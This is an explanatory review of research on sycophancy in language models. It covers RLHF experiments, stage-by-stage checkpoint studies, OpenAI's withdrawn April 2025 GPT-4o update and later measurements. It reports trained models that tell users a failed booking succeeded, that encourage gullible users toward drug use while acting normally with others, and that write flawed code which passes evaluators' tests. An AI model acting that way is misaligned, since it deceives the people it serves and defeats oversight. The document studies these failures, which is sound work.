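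In one setting, users asked political questions that revealed their views. The model often agreed with them at the start, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views. In another, users discussed a temptation, such as using drugs, with a therapy chatbot and rated it highly if it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to do this within a few rounds. In a third, users asked for help with a booking that was bound to fail because of a technical error. They could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

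A model rewarded for encouraging drug use learns to do it, which is not very surprising. Williams and colleagues found a more important result when they made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information in that minority's prompts hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating users differently in this way may or may not imply a goal, but it makes the behaviour hard to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy.

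Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety training into each round and using other models to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model learned subtler forms of manipulation or did better on safety tests while still behaving badly.

The experiment assumed the users' tastes, so it does not measure how many real people would reward such replies, but it shows that averaging over many users gives less protection than one might hope. A rater bias that is negligible across a whole dataset can still determine the model's replies in the few conversations where it applies, if something in the prompt identifies those conversations.

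### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Feedback can go wrong even when raters don't favor answers that agree with them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied evaluators who were trying to judge correctness. It compared their verdicts with known answers before and after RLHF, and found that RLHF could lead models to mislead them. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had written. The programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually check for.

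Earlier studies had found such effects with rewards designed to be exploited, but here the researchers used ordinary RLHF. The result isn't sycophancy in the strict sense, because the evaluator has expressed no view for the model to agree with. It is the same kind of failure as the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object, or the fluent answer that raters cannot tell is wrong. An assistant trained on such feedback could become better at defending a user's mistakes as well as its own.

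### From possible causes to the actual cause

These experiments establish that training data and rewards can cause sycophancy, and that changing them can reduce it. In the best of them, little else differed between the conditions, which makes them stronger evidence than a correlation in preference data. The experiments also cover several ways that training can cause sycophancy, including two that involve no visible reward for agreeing.

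Sycophancy in a commercial model such as GPT-4 could have come from biased ratings, warmth training or the choice of teacher models, so finding it is not enough to identify the cause. Yang and colleagues, in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how strongly training examples align with a direction in a model's activations that they associate with sycophancy. Preference data scored consistently higher than SFT data only for OLMo 3, which would fit with a signal in that model's preference data that people can't see by reading it. An experiment that varies the preferences and leaves the SFT examples alone could therefore miss a large part of the cause.

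Most of the models were also small, and the researchers chose interventions they expected to have an effect. Even the experiment on GPT-4o shows only what an extra round of training did to it, not how it acquired its existing tendencies. In 2023, Wei and colleagues noticed in preliminary tests that ChatGPT and Bard were not significantly sycophantic on questions where Flan-PaLM was, and guessed that additional training data or hidden instructions might explain the difference.

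## The stage of training at which sycophancy appears

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can measure sycophancy at each checkpoint to see when it rose in a released model, which the experiments on altered feedback could not show. But the data, objective and length of training all change between stages, so if sycophancy rises after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), researchers can identify the stage but not which of these changes was responsible.

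### An early disagreement about base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave Anthropic's models questions in which a user states an opinion and then asks for the model's. In a typical question, Alice introduces herself as a language researcher, disagrees with a claim about her field, and asks whether the model agrees with it. Larger models took the user's side more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none behaved in much the same way. Perez and colleagues called this worrying but perhaps expected, since pretraining text contains conversations between people with similar views.

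The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling because a base model has no information about the character labelled "Assistant" in its prompt, and so no obvious reason to predict confidently that this character agrees with Alice. In 2023 nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on the questions about language research. One of them, davinci, gave the answer matching the user's view an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would be neutral. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

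Readers suggested several explanations for the conflict, but none accounted for it well. Scoring the answers differently gave very similar results. Using Anthropic's wording at the end of the prompt raised davinci's figure only to 56.7%. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had already trained its "base" models to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez replied that it had not. The remaining possible explanation is that the companies used different pretraining text. Wei and colleagues later found that Google's larger base models also tended to agree with the user, and Yao and colleagues still list the question as an open disagreement in the field.

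The finding that RLHF hardly mattered also depends on the test. Sharma and colleagues saw deference and biased feedback rise during reinforcement learning in an older Anthropic model that Perez and colleagues had also studied. RLHF can apparently leave agreement with users' opinions roughly unchanged while increasing other kinds of sycophancy.

### Nine comparisons in open pipelines

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues ran three tests on the published stages of three small open models. In the first, they argued for a wrong answer to a mathematical or medical question that the model could answer correctly, sometimes citing an invented source. Half the time the argument followed the model's answer, and half the time it came before the question in a new conversation. The second test reused the opinion questions from 2022. The third averaged four measures from *ELEPHANT*. The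 table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
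| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine rows, and three of those four are for OLMo 3. DPO did not consistently raise the scores of the other two models, so its effect seems to depend on the particular training pipeline.

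The later stages of training mattered more than they appear to from the raw scores. The SFT versions had at least 92% of the score that the models had after preference optimization, with the lowest ratio on Tülu 3's opinions (84.8 against 92.0). But a model that ignored the user would score about 50% on this test. Counting only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3's SFT version had 34.8 of 42.0 points, or 83%, and OLMo 3's SFT version had only 68% of the released model's excess.

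Most of OLMo 3's later rise in sycophancy on opinions came from the final stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which added 11.7 points. DPO, which uses preference data, added 2.2. The final stage is supposed to reward answers that a program can check, so it is odd that it increased agreement with people's politics and philosophy. Yang and colleagues do not explain the increase, and they could not score this stage's training examples as they did for the others because OLMo 3's developers release only the prompts and rewards.

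The prompt format may have raised the base models' scores on the first test, which are higher than any later score in the same family. Yang and colleagues had to give base models a plain transcript, and for objections after an answer this transcript ends with the label "Revised Answer:". That label probably makes a model that continues text more likely to give a different answer. The assistants received the same objections in their usual chat format, without the label. The higher base-model scores therefore may not show that training as an assistant mostly reduces sycophancy.

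This test also always proposes a specific wrong answer, whereas the large rise that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3 came from objections that named no alternative. The 3.3-point rise in the table therefore does not rule out a much larger effect from such objections.

### Sycophancy in the training examples

Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each model's activations when its answer agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They measured how far training examples point along that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, depending on the model family. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets.

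Counting examples in this way is a poor measure of preference data's effect. DPO trains on the difference between two responses, so two datasets with the same average can have opposite effects, depending on which response in each pair the labels favour. Yang and colleagues found that the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, which suggests that preference optimization pushes models towards sycophancy, although the models did not always become more sycophantic.

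The direction is also an uncertain measure of sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets tend to involve personas, named individuals and words such as "pleased" and "glad". The direction came from questions that open with a short biography of a named user, so it may respond partly to cheerful writing about people. Adding it to OLMo 3's activations increased sycophancy in open-ended replies by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26.5 for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3. The results for behaviour at each stage are better evidence than the dataset scores.

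### How far a claim pushes a model

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage is a base model and the versions trained from it. They measured separately the two things that determine how many answers change after a suggestion: how strongly the suggestion pushes the model, and the original answer's lead in log-probability, which the push has to overcome.

Suppose a base model and its post-trained version both answer the same five two-option questions correctly. Post-training has made the model four times as firm on every question and doubled the effect of a user's remark, from 1.6 to 3.2.

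| Question | Base model's lead | After a push of 1.6 | Descendant's lead | After a push of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Switches | 2.0 | Switches |
| 2 | 1.0 | Switches | 4.0 | Keeps its answer |
| 3 | 1.5 | Switches | 6.0 | Keeps its answer |
| 4 | 2.0 | Keeps its answer | 8.0 | Keeps its answer |
| 5 | 3.0 | Keeps its answer | 12.0 | Keeps its answer |

The base model switches its answer on 60% of the questions and its descendant on 20%, so on a benchmark, training would appear to have cut sycophancy by two-thirds. But the remark multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 5 in the base model and about 25 in the descendant. When both models start with the same lead of 2.0, the order reverses, and the descendant switches (question 1) while the base model keeps its answer (question 4).

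The extra firmness isn't necessarily a benefit. If the descendant's answer to question 3 had been wrong and the user had suggested the right one, a lead of 6.0 would have made the descendant keep its wrong answer.

Real models show something like this pattern. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the top answer's typical lead over the second-ranked answer two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on three of their four question sets changed by only a few points. When the user's suggestion came with the question, post-trained models switched answers less often than their base models, although the suggestion pushed them no less strongly.

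Every base model already showed deference. Yao and colleagues attributed the same suggestion to different people and ranked the versions by how far each one moved the model. A professor's statement moved base models further than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and the user's own insistence moved them further still. They checked ten such comparisons in five lineages and on four question sets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the comparison came out the same way in the base model and its released descendant.

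Some of this movement has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, but it raised the probability of B by at least half as much as the professor's statement did. In base models, a statement from the professor or the user raised the log-odds of B by only about one unit more than this bare mention did. Post-training widened that gap to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family. Post-training can therefore greatly strengthen deference, but it did not create it in these models.

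Deference in base models bears directly on whether sycophancy needs an internal optimizer that seeks approval, because pretraining has no rater to please. Pretraining data contains a great deal of text in which someone states an answer and the following text repeats it. A network that learned to use a stated answer to predict the next words would defer to users without representing their approval. A base model could still perform internal search, but the behaviour does not require it.

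### Conflicting results on the same base models

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave base and released models from five families multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, examples with wrong answers, or an invented earlier reply from the assistant. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's answer with it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times, and the released version about 5,950 times. In four of the five families, the base version flipped less than 5% as often as the released version.

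Differences in firmness can't explain this, because base models usually have smaller leads, which should make them flip more easily. Part of the gap could come from reporting counts, because a model that often misses the plain question has fewer correct answers to lose. But Gupta and colleagues also report OLMo-2's flip rate on questions it answered correctly on its own, which rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The totals also cover seven kinds of cue, only one of which is a suggestion from the user, so many of the flips are not deference to a user.

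The two studies share four base models and two question sets, so their results probably differ because of the prompts. Yao and colleagues ran base models with and without a chat format and found that the format neither created nor removed deference, which makes the exact wording a more likely cause. Running each study's prompts through the other's measurements would test this with fairly little effort.

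The internal measurements of Gupta and colleagues conflict less with those of the other study. They tested whether a base model's activations could predict which questions the model trained from it would flip on. The score was 0.70 when the prompt included a user's suggestion and 0.54 when the same questions appeared without one, where 0.5 is chance. Five other cues raised the score by only 0.03 on average. The base models evidently represented the user's suggestion internally, even though they seldom acted on it in these prompts.

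### Objections to an answer already given

Yao and colleagues found a different pattern for capitulation than for deference. After a model had answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They divided the questions into fifths by how firm the model's answer was. The three base models that could follow the conversation well enough to measure gave up at most 20% of their answers in any fifth, except for Qwen2.5, which exceeded 20% in its two least firm fifths. Every post-trained model gave up more answers than its base model at every level of firmness. Even in the firmest fifth, released models gave up between 6% and 52% of their answers.

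The capitulation rate had already risen after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT version capitulated most and DPO reduced the rate. Blank and colleagues also saw a fall in Tülu 3, but their main result was a large rise under DPO in OLMo 3. In OLMo-2, the rate rose with SFT, then with DPO, and again in the final version. Three base models is a small sample, though. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers under a bare challenge about half the time.

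Naming an alternative made a large difference. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed their answers on only 12% to 52%. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every training stage after the base model. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's remark as evidence should change its loosely held answers more often than its firm ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 also switched on about half the questions at every level of firmness, so base models can also give in to this kind of objection.

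Huang and Cai covered far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, and found both deference and capitulation before post-training in most of them. One of their measures is how much more often a model abandons a verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. This difference changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. In OLMo 3 7B, one post-training route lowered capitulation and another raised it.

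Huang and Cai's result conflicts with the claim that capitulation begins with post-training, but the two studies measured slightly different things. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, while Yao and colleagues tested answers that the model had chosen and got right. A model may more readily abandon a verdict it did not produce. Huang and Cai also tested both possible verdicts on each moral question, so their measure includes cases where the user talks the model out of a bad verdict. Their main measure uses an opinion that names the other side, the same kind of objection that changed the Llama base model's answers.

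A "base model" can already have been trained on instruction data. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference in abandoned verdicts rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. Extra switching after bare challenges rose about 2,000 steps later. Both increases came before the checkpoint that researchers call the base model. A comparison starting from that checkpoint would date the rise to "pretraining", although it came with the kind of data usually associated with SFT.

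Sycophancy appears at different stages in other lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B deferred and capitulated at its first published checkpoint and showed no clear trend over the next 52. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed fairly low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27, even though the model's pretraining text had included instruction-style material. Early exposure to such material is therefore not enough by itself to produce capitulation.

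### The questions on which a model yields

Two checkpoints can have the same average and yield on different questions. Huang and Cai recorded how strongly each checkpoint yielded on each of 240 moral questions, and called this record an item map. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map. Some verdicts are unstable even when nobody objects, so they first made the prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its map. The score is

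I = 1 − (error with the map) / (error without it).

It is 0 if the map adds nothing and 1 if it removes all the remaining error.

Base models scored poorly, with a median of 0.03 across 29 lineages and none above 0.31. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, SFT checkpoints scored between 0.39 and 0.89. In most of the recipes that Huang and Cai followed stage by stage, the DPO checkpoint already predicted most of the final map, although most of OLMo-2 32B's map formed during the later reinforcement learning.

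Hermes-3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, but they responded very differently to an opposing opinion on one question. In it, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend *because* the friend was deathly allergic to nuts, and the assistant has given a verdict on whether this was wrong. Hermes-3 had a 12% chance of abandoning the verdict after a neutral remark and a 94% chance after an opposing opinion. For Meta's model, the chances were 49% and 60%.

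These results weaken the case for treating a high sycophancy score after SFT as evidence of a settled behaviour. An SFT checkpoint may be as sycophantic on average as the released model, while later training changes which questions it gives way on. The average is then of little use for finding a model's worst failures. Huang and Cai took the 20% of questions on which the DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 70B gave way most and found that 90% of them were also in the released model's worst 20%. For a model trained from the same base by another route, the overlap was only 50%.

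The results differ when training skips SFT. When developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo 3 7B base model, the base model's map predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the remaining variation in the five resulting models. SFT therefore seems to cause much of the rearrangement, at least in this family.

### Preferences that enter before preference optimization

Sycophancy that appears during SFT may have originated in another model's preference training. Much of the SFT data in open pipelines comes from larger commercial models that have already had preference training. If raters' approval made the larger model flatter its users, a small model could learn flattery by imitating it and show sycophancy by the end of SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. One public dataset of human preferences scored lower on their sycophancy direction than either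 the SFT or the preference data, but that is weak evidence about the private ratings used to train the commercial models.

The same influence can reach pretraining. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 base model was the exception, with about 5,580 flips against 3,680 for its released version. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the result, but they cannot test it. The explanation fits Yao and colleagues' conversations, in which Qwen2.5 gave up more loosely held answers than any other base model.

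Preferences borrowed from earlier assistants cannot be the whole explanation, because some base models already tended to agree with users before chatbot text became common on the internet. These include Google's larger PaLM models and the Anthropic models that Perez and colleagues tested in 2022. Some deference can evidently come from imitating people. A cleaner test for newer models would be to run SFT twice from an old base model, once on responses written by people and once on responses from a preference-trained assistant, and compare how often the resulting models capitulate.

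The open pipelines also lack the most useful evidence, because no human rater chose between replies in the preference data of Tülu 3 or OLMo 3. Preference optimization added little sycophancy to these models, but we can infer almost nothing from this about whether feedback from human raters, or from users clicking a thumbs-up, would add more. The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* goes further than the evidence on this point.

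The evidence includes large models as well as small ones. Yang and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, but Yao and colleagues repeated their single-prompt measurements on Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion and found similar patterns. Huang and Cai included models of up to 70 billion. However, commercial pipelines can also combine several reward signals and collect new feedback from users after release, and none of these checkpoint studies covers either practice.

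### Amplification and earlier origins

Later training could also strongly amplify sycophancy that appears early. Shapira and colleagues take the starting rate of agreement as given in their theory, and that rate could come from a base model or an SFT checkpoint.

Percentage points can understate such an increase when scores are already high. Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose 7.2 points during DPO, from 84.8% to 92.0%. This roughly doubled the odds of agreement, from 5.6 to 11.5, and cut the share of replies that took the other side by nearly half. OLMo 3's rise from 81.8% to 93.5% in its final stage multiplied the odds by about 3.2. These figures are averages over many questions and do not show the change on any particular one, but the increases are large enough that "secondary" may be the wrong word for the later stages.

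The DPO stage that increased Tülu 3's agreement with opinions also lowered its tendency to give up correct answers, from 50.9% to 45.1%. A single reward for pleasing the user would probably have raised both. The split is easier to explain if the two behaviours are partly separate habits, though an approval-seeking model that had learned what its judge liked in each situation could also behave this way.

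### Advice and the contribution of each stage

Training stages also contribute differently to social sycophancy. Base models often produced incoherent advice, so Yang and colleagues also scored the coherent replies separately, which made up 31% to 48% of the replies to open-ended requests. In these, the base models already accepted the user's framing more than 90% of the time, compared with 63% for people. Validation and indirectness rose sharply in later stages. In OLMo 3, the share of coherent replies that validated the user rose from 47% in the base model to 84% after SFT and 89% after DPO.

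The average score does not show that different forms of sycophancy moved in opposite directions at the preference stage. For posts in which a forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, DPO raised OLMo 3's rate of validation from 74.0% to 87.6% and its rate of indirectness from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered its acceptance of the writer's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. The model became gentler with these writers but more willing to question their accounts.

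Pretraining can explain the basic tendency to move toward a claim in the prompt, and probably the habit of accepting a user's framing. Training on instructions and example replies, whether developers call it mid-training or SFT, is the most likely explanation for much of the validation and indirectness. It is also the most likely reason models give in when a user objects without giving a reason, although some base models do this too.

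Preference optimization can explain why all of these become stronger or weaker, and much of why a model ends up giving in on some questions and not others. In OLMo 3 it can also explain most of the capitulation to bare objections, since the rate after SFT was less than half the rate after DPO. GPT-4's apology about rice was also a capitulation to a bare objection, but OpenAI has not published that model's intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders cannot tell whether it learned to give in through example replies, raters' choices, or both.

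## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and later measurements of deployed models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. The company described the episode and the training change behind it in a short notice the week of the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer post on 2 May.

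### Rollout and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

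By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt is quick because it needs no retraining, but it affects a model's replies less than further training does, as OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

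The previous version, from late March, already showed some sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had in mind when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April update therefore made an existing tendency worse, so explaining the update does not explain where GPT-4o's sycophancy came from.

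### What changed in the reward

OpenAI has not published the weights of the reward signals it trains on, or how it combines them. The simplest method would be a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r is the score one signal gives a response, and each w is that signal's weight. The reward tilt of the total, meaning how much it favours agreement on average, is then the sum of the signals' tilts with the same weights.

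The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Unlike ordinary preference data, these clicks come from people who asked the question themselves, see a single reply and choose whether to rate it. Shapira and colleagues expected ratings to lean more towards agreement when the rater had also asked the question. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses.

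OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It does not say what the primary signal is. The weighted sum shows how this could happen without anyone altering that signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores corrections 0.30 above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.50 above corrections. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the total tilt is

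−0.30 + 0.50w.

Once w passes 0.6, the total favours agreement, and strong optimization can turn even a small tilt into a large change in behaviour.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Similar arithmetic could explain why the separate tests did not reveal the problem. If three changes each add 0.12 to a tilt of −0.30, any one or two leave it negative, but all three bring it to +0.06. However, two of the changes that OpenAI names, fresher training data and improved memory, are not reward signals. Memory lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

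### A similar experiment at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding such a signal to the training of another company's model, Meta's Llama. They trained a reward model to predict heart reactions to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama that differed only in the weight on the predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

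Han and colleagues then gave the three versions to randomly chosen groups of users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. People often leave a heart as they end a friendly conversation, and the model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when it was optimized too hard for hearts.

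Han and colleagues' experiment shows that a fairly small weight on users' approval can change a deployed model's manner while somewhat reducing the other qualities its developers want. It cannot confirm OpenAI's explanation, because they did not measure sycophancy.

Another Meta team was more cautious with such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for entertaining chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, but ended up using only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, whose data the team could control more closely. The paper leaves open how to use user signals well in reinforcement learning. The annotators were ranking replies by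 how engaging they were, though, so the team's caution was more about noise in the user signals than about the risk of training models to please users.

### The checks before release

The April update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score responses to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. A model can start praising bad business plans without getting worse at mathematics, and OpenAI later concluded that these evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

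None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy specifically. The company's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had begun evaluating its Claude models for it in 2022.

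OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two replies, and usage, and these results were good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, among the candidates OpenAI tested, users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

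The remaining check was a trial by experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and released the model. The software developer and blogger Willison calls this the biggest miss of the episode.

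### Approval as reward and as launch test

Willison's criticism is fair, but the A/B test results that helped to justify the release were also less independent than they looked, because users' approval had also helped to train the model. If users reward flattering replies, training makes those replies more common, and the extra approval then appears as an improvement in the A/B test.

The A/B test could still catch some mistakes. A reward model only predicts what users will like, and training may produce replies that score well but annoy real people, which users' reactions in the test would reveal. Those reactions cannot reveal that a reply users like is bad for them, because the reward model correctly predicted that they would like it.

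Han and colleagues at Meta compared ten earlier versions of their assistant and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted rate of heart reactions and the rate in live tests. They recommend using the same predictions both to train new models and to screen them. They say developers must combine the predictions with separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because on their own they mainly capture positive tone.

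The A/B testers liked a model that the public then ridiculed, which is a little odd. The people who complained may not have been typical users. Some may have been reacting to conversations that others had posted, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that people do not especially favour flattery aimed at someone else. Others may have enjoyed the praise at first and then tired of it. OpenAI's first account supports this last explanation to some extent, because in it the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

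In that account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would help with flattery that people tire of, but not with flattery they keep enjoying. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. These promises go further because OpenAI would be judging the model by something other than approval.

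### How much the episode can establish

Sycophancy became much more noticeable when the update arrived, and OpenAI dealt with it by removing the update. This timing is good evidence that the update as a whole increased sycophancy, but the evidence for any particular cause is much weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the thumbs signal had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but give no figures for it.

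An *ablation* would test this by repeating the training with one ingredient removed. OpenAI did not report one in either of its two accounts or in the GPT-5 system card's discussion of sycophancy, which refers back to the episode. No outside group appears to have published one either, and outsiders would need OpenAI's reward signals and user data to do it. A full test of the three suspected ingredients would take eight training runs, one for each combination. OpenAI may already have some of the results, because its engineers had created many candidate versions with slightly different recipes.

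OpenAI's explanation does not require the model to scheme or want approval, since a changed reward can also strengthen a habit of agreeing. According to that explanation, the reward had moved away from what OpenAI wanted, which resembles outer misalignment. But OpenAI's accounts include no measurements of the model's internals, so they cannot rule out an internal goal.

### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

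When OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. This method resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues later analysed. Anthropic has also published results on sycophancy, first in a post on users' wellbeing that covers its Claude 4.5 models, then in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In every case, the company tested its own models.

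| Models | Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Fixed prompts resembling real traffic | 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, 0.040 for its reasoning model, 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better) | Not described |
| GPT-5's fast model and GPT-4o | Random sample of live responses | Sycophancy 69% less common for free users, 75% for paying users | Not described |
| Claude 4.5 models and Opus 4.1 | Long conversations with a model playing the user | Scores 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 | Another model, with human spot-checks |
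| Claude in use, March and April 2026 | Real conversations seeking personal guidance | Sycophancy in 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5; people checked a small subset of its gradings of shared conversations |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 | Continuing real relationship conversations in which older models had been sycophantic | About half the rate for Opus 4.7 | Automated |

The GPT-5 results are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o version in use that summer, not the one it had withdrawn. It reports the fall in live sycophancy as a percentage, without the starting rate. A fall of 69% would leave 3.1% of responses sycophantic if the rate had been 10%, and 0.3% if it had been 1%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If so, GPT-5 could have learned forms of flattery that the grader misses, and the test would miss them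 too. Training would then have repeated part of the April mistake, relying on an automated score instead of users' approval.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI now lets customers choose between personalities, including a friendly one.

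OpenAI's newer system cards give more attention to related problems. According to an addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users try, over long conversations, to draw the model into unsafe replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The model did about as well as its predecessor. The card's safety section has no separate score for sycophancy. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not list one either, though it covers jailbreaks, misaligned actions and oversight in some detail. A model can encourage emotional reliance without agreeing with anything false, so these results do not continue the sycophancy measurements reported for GPT-5.

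### Claude under different tests

The Claude 4.5 models look much worse in a second test in Anthropic's post on wellbeing. The researchers gave them parts of older conversations, shared by users, in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Each model had to continue the conversation, reading the earlier replies as its own. Opus 4.5, which had done very well in new conversations, corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected for conversations in which Claude had gone wrong, so some probably needed no correction, but it still saw significant room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushing back. Testers sometimes found this tendency excessive, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus 4.5.

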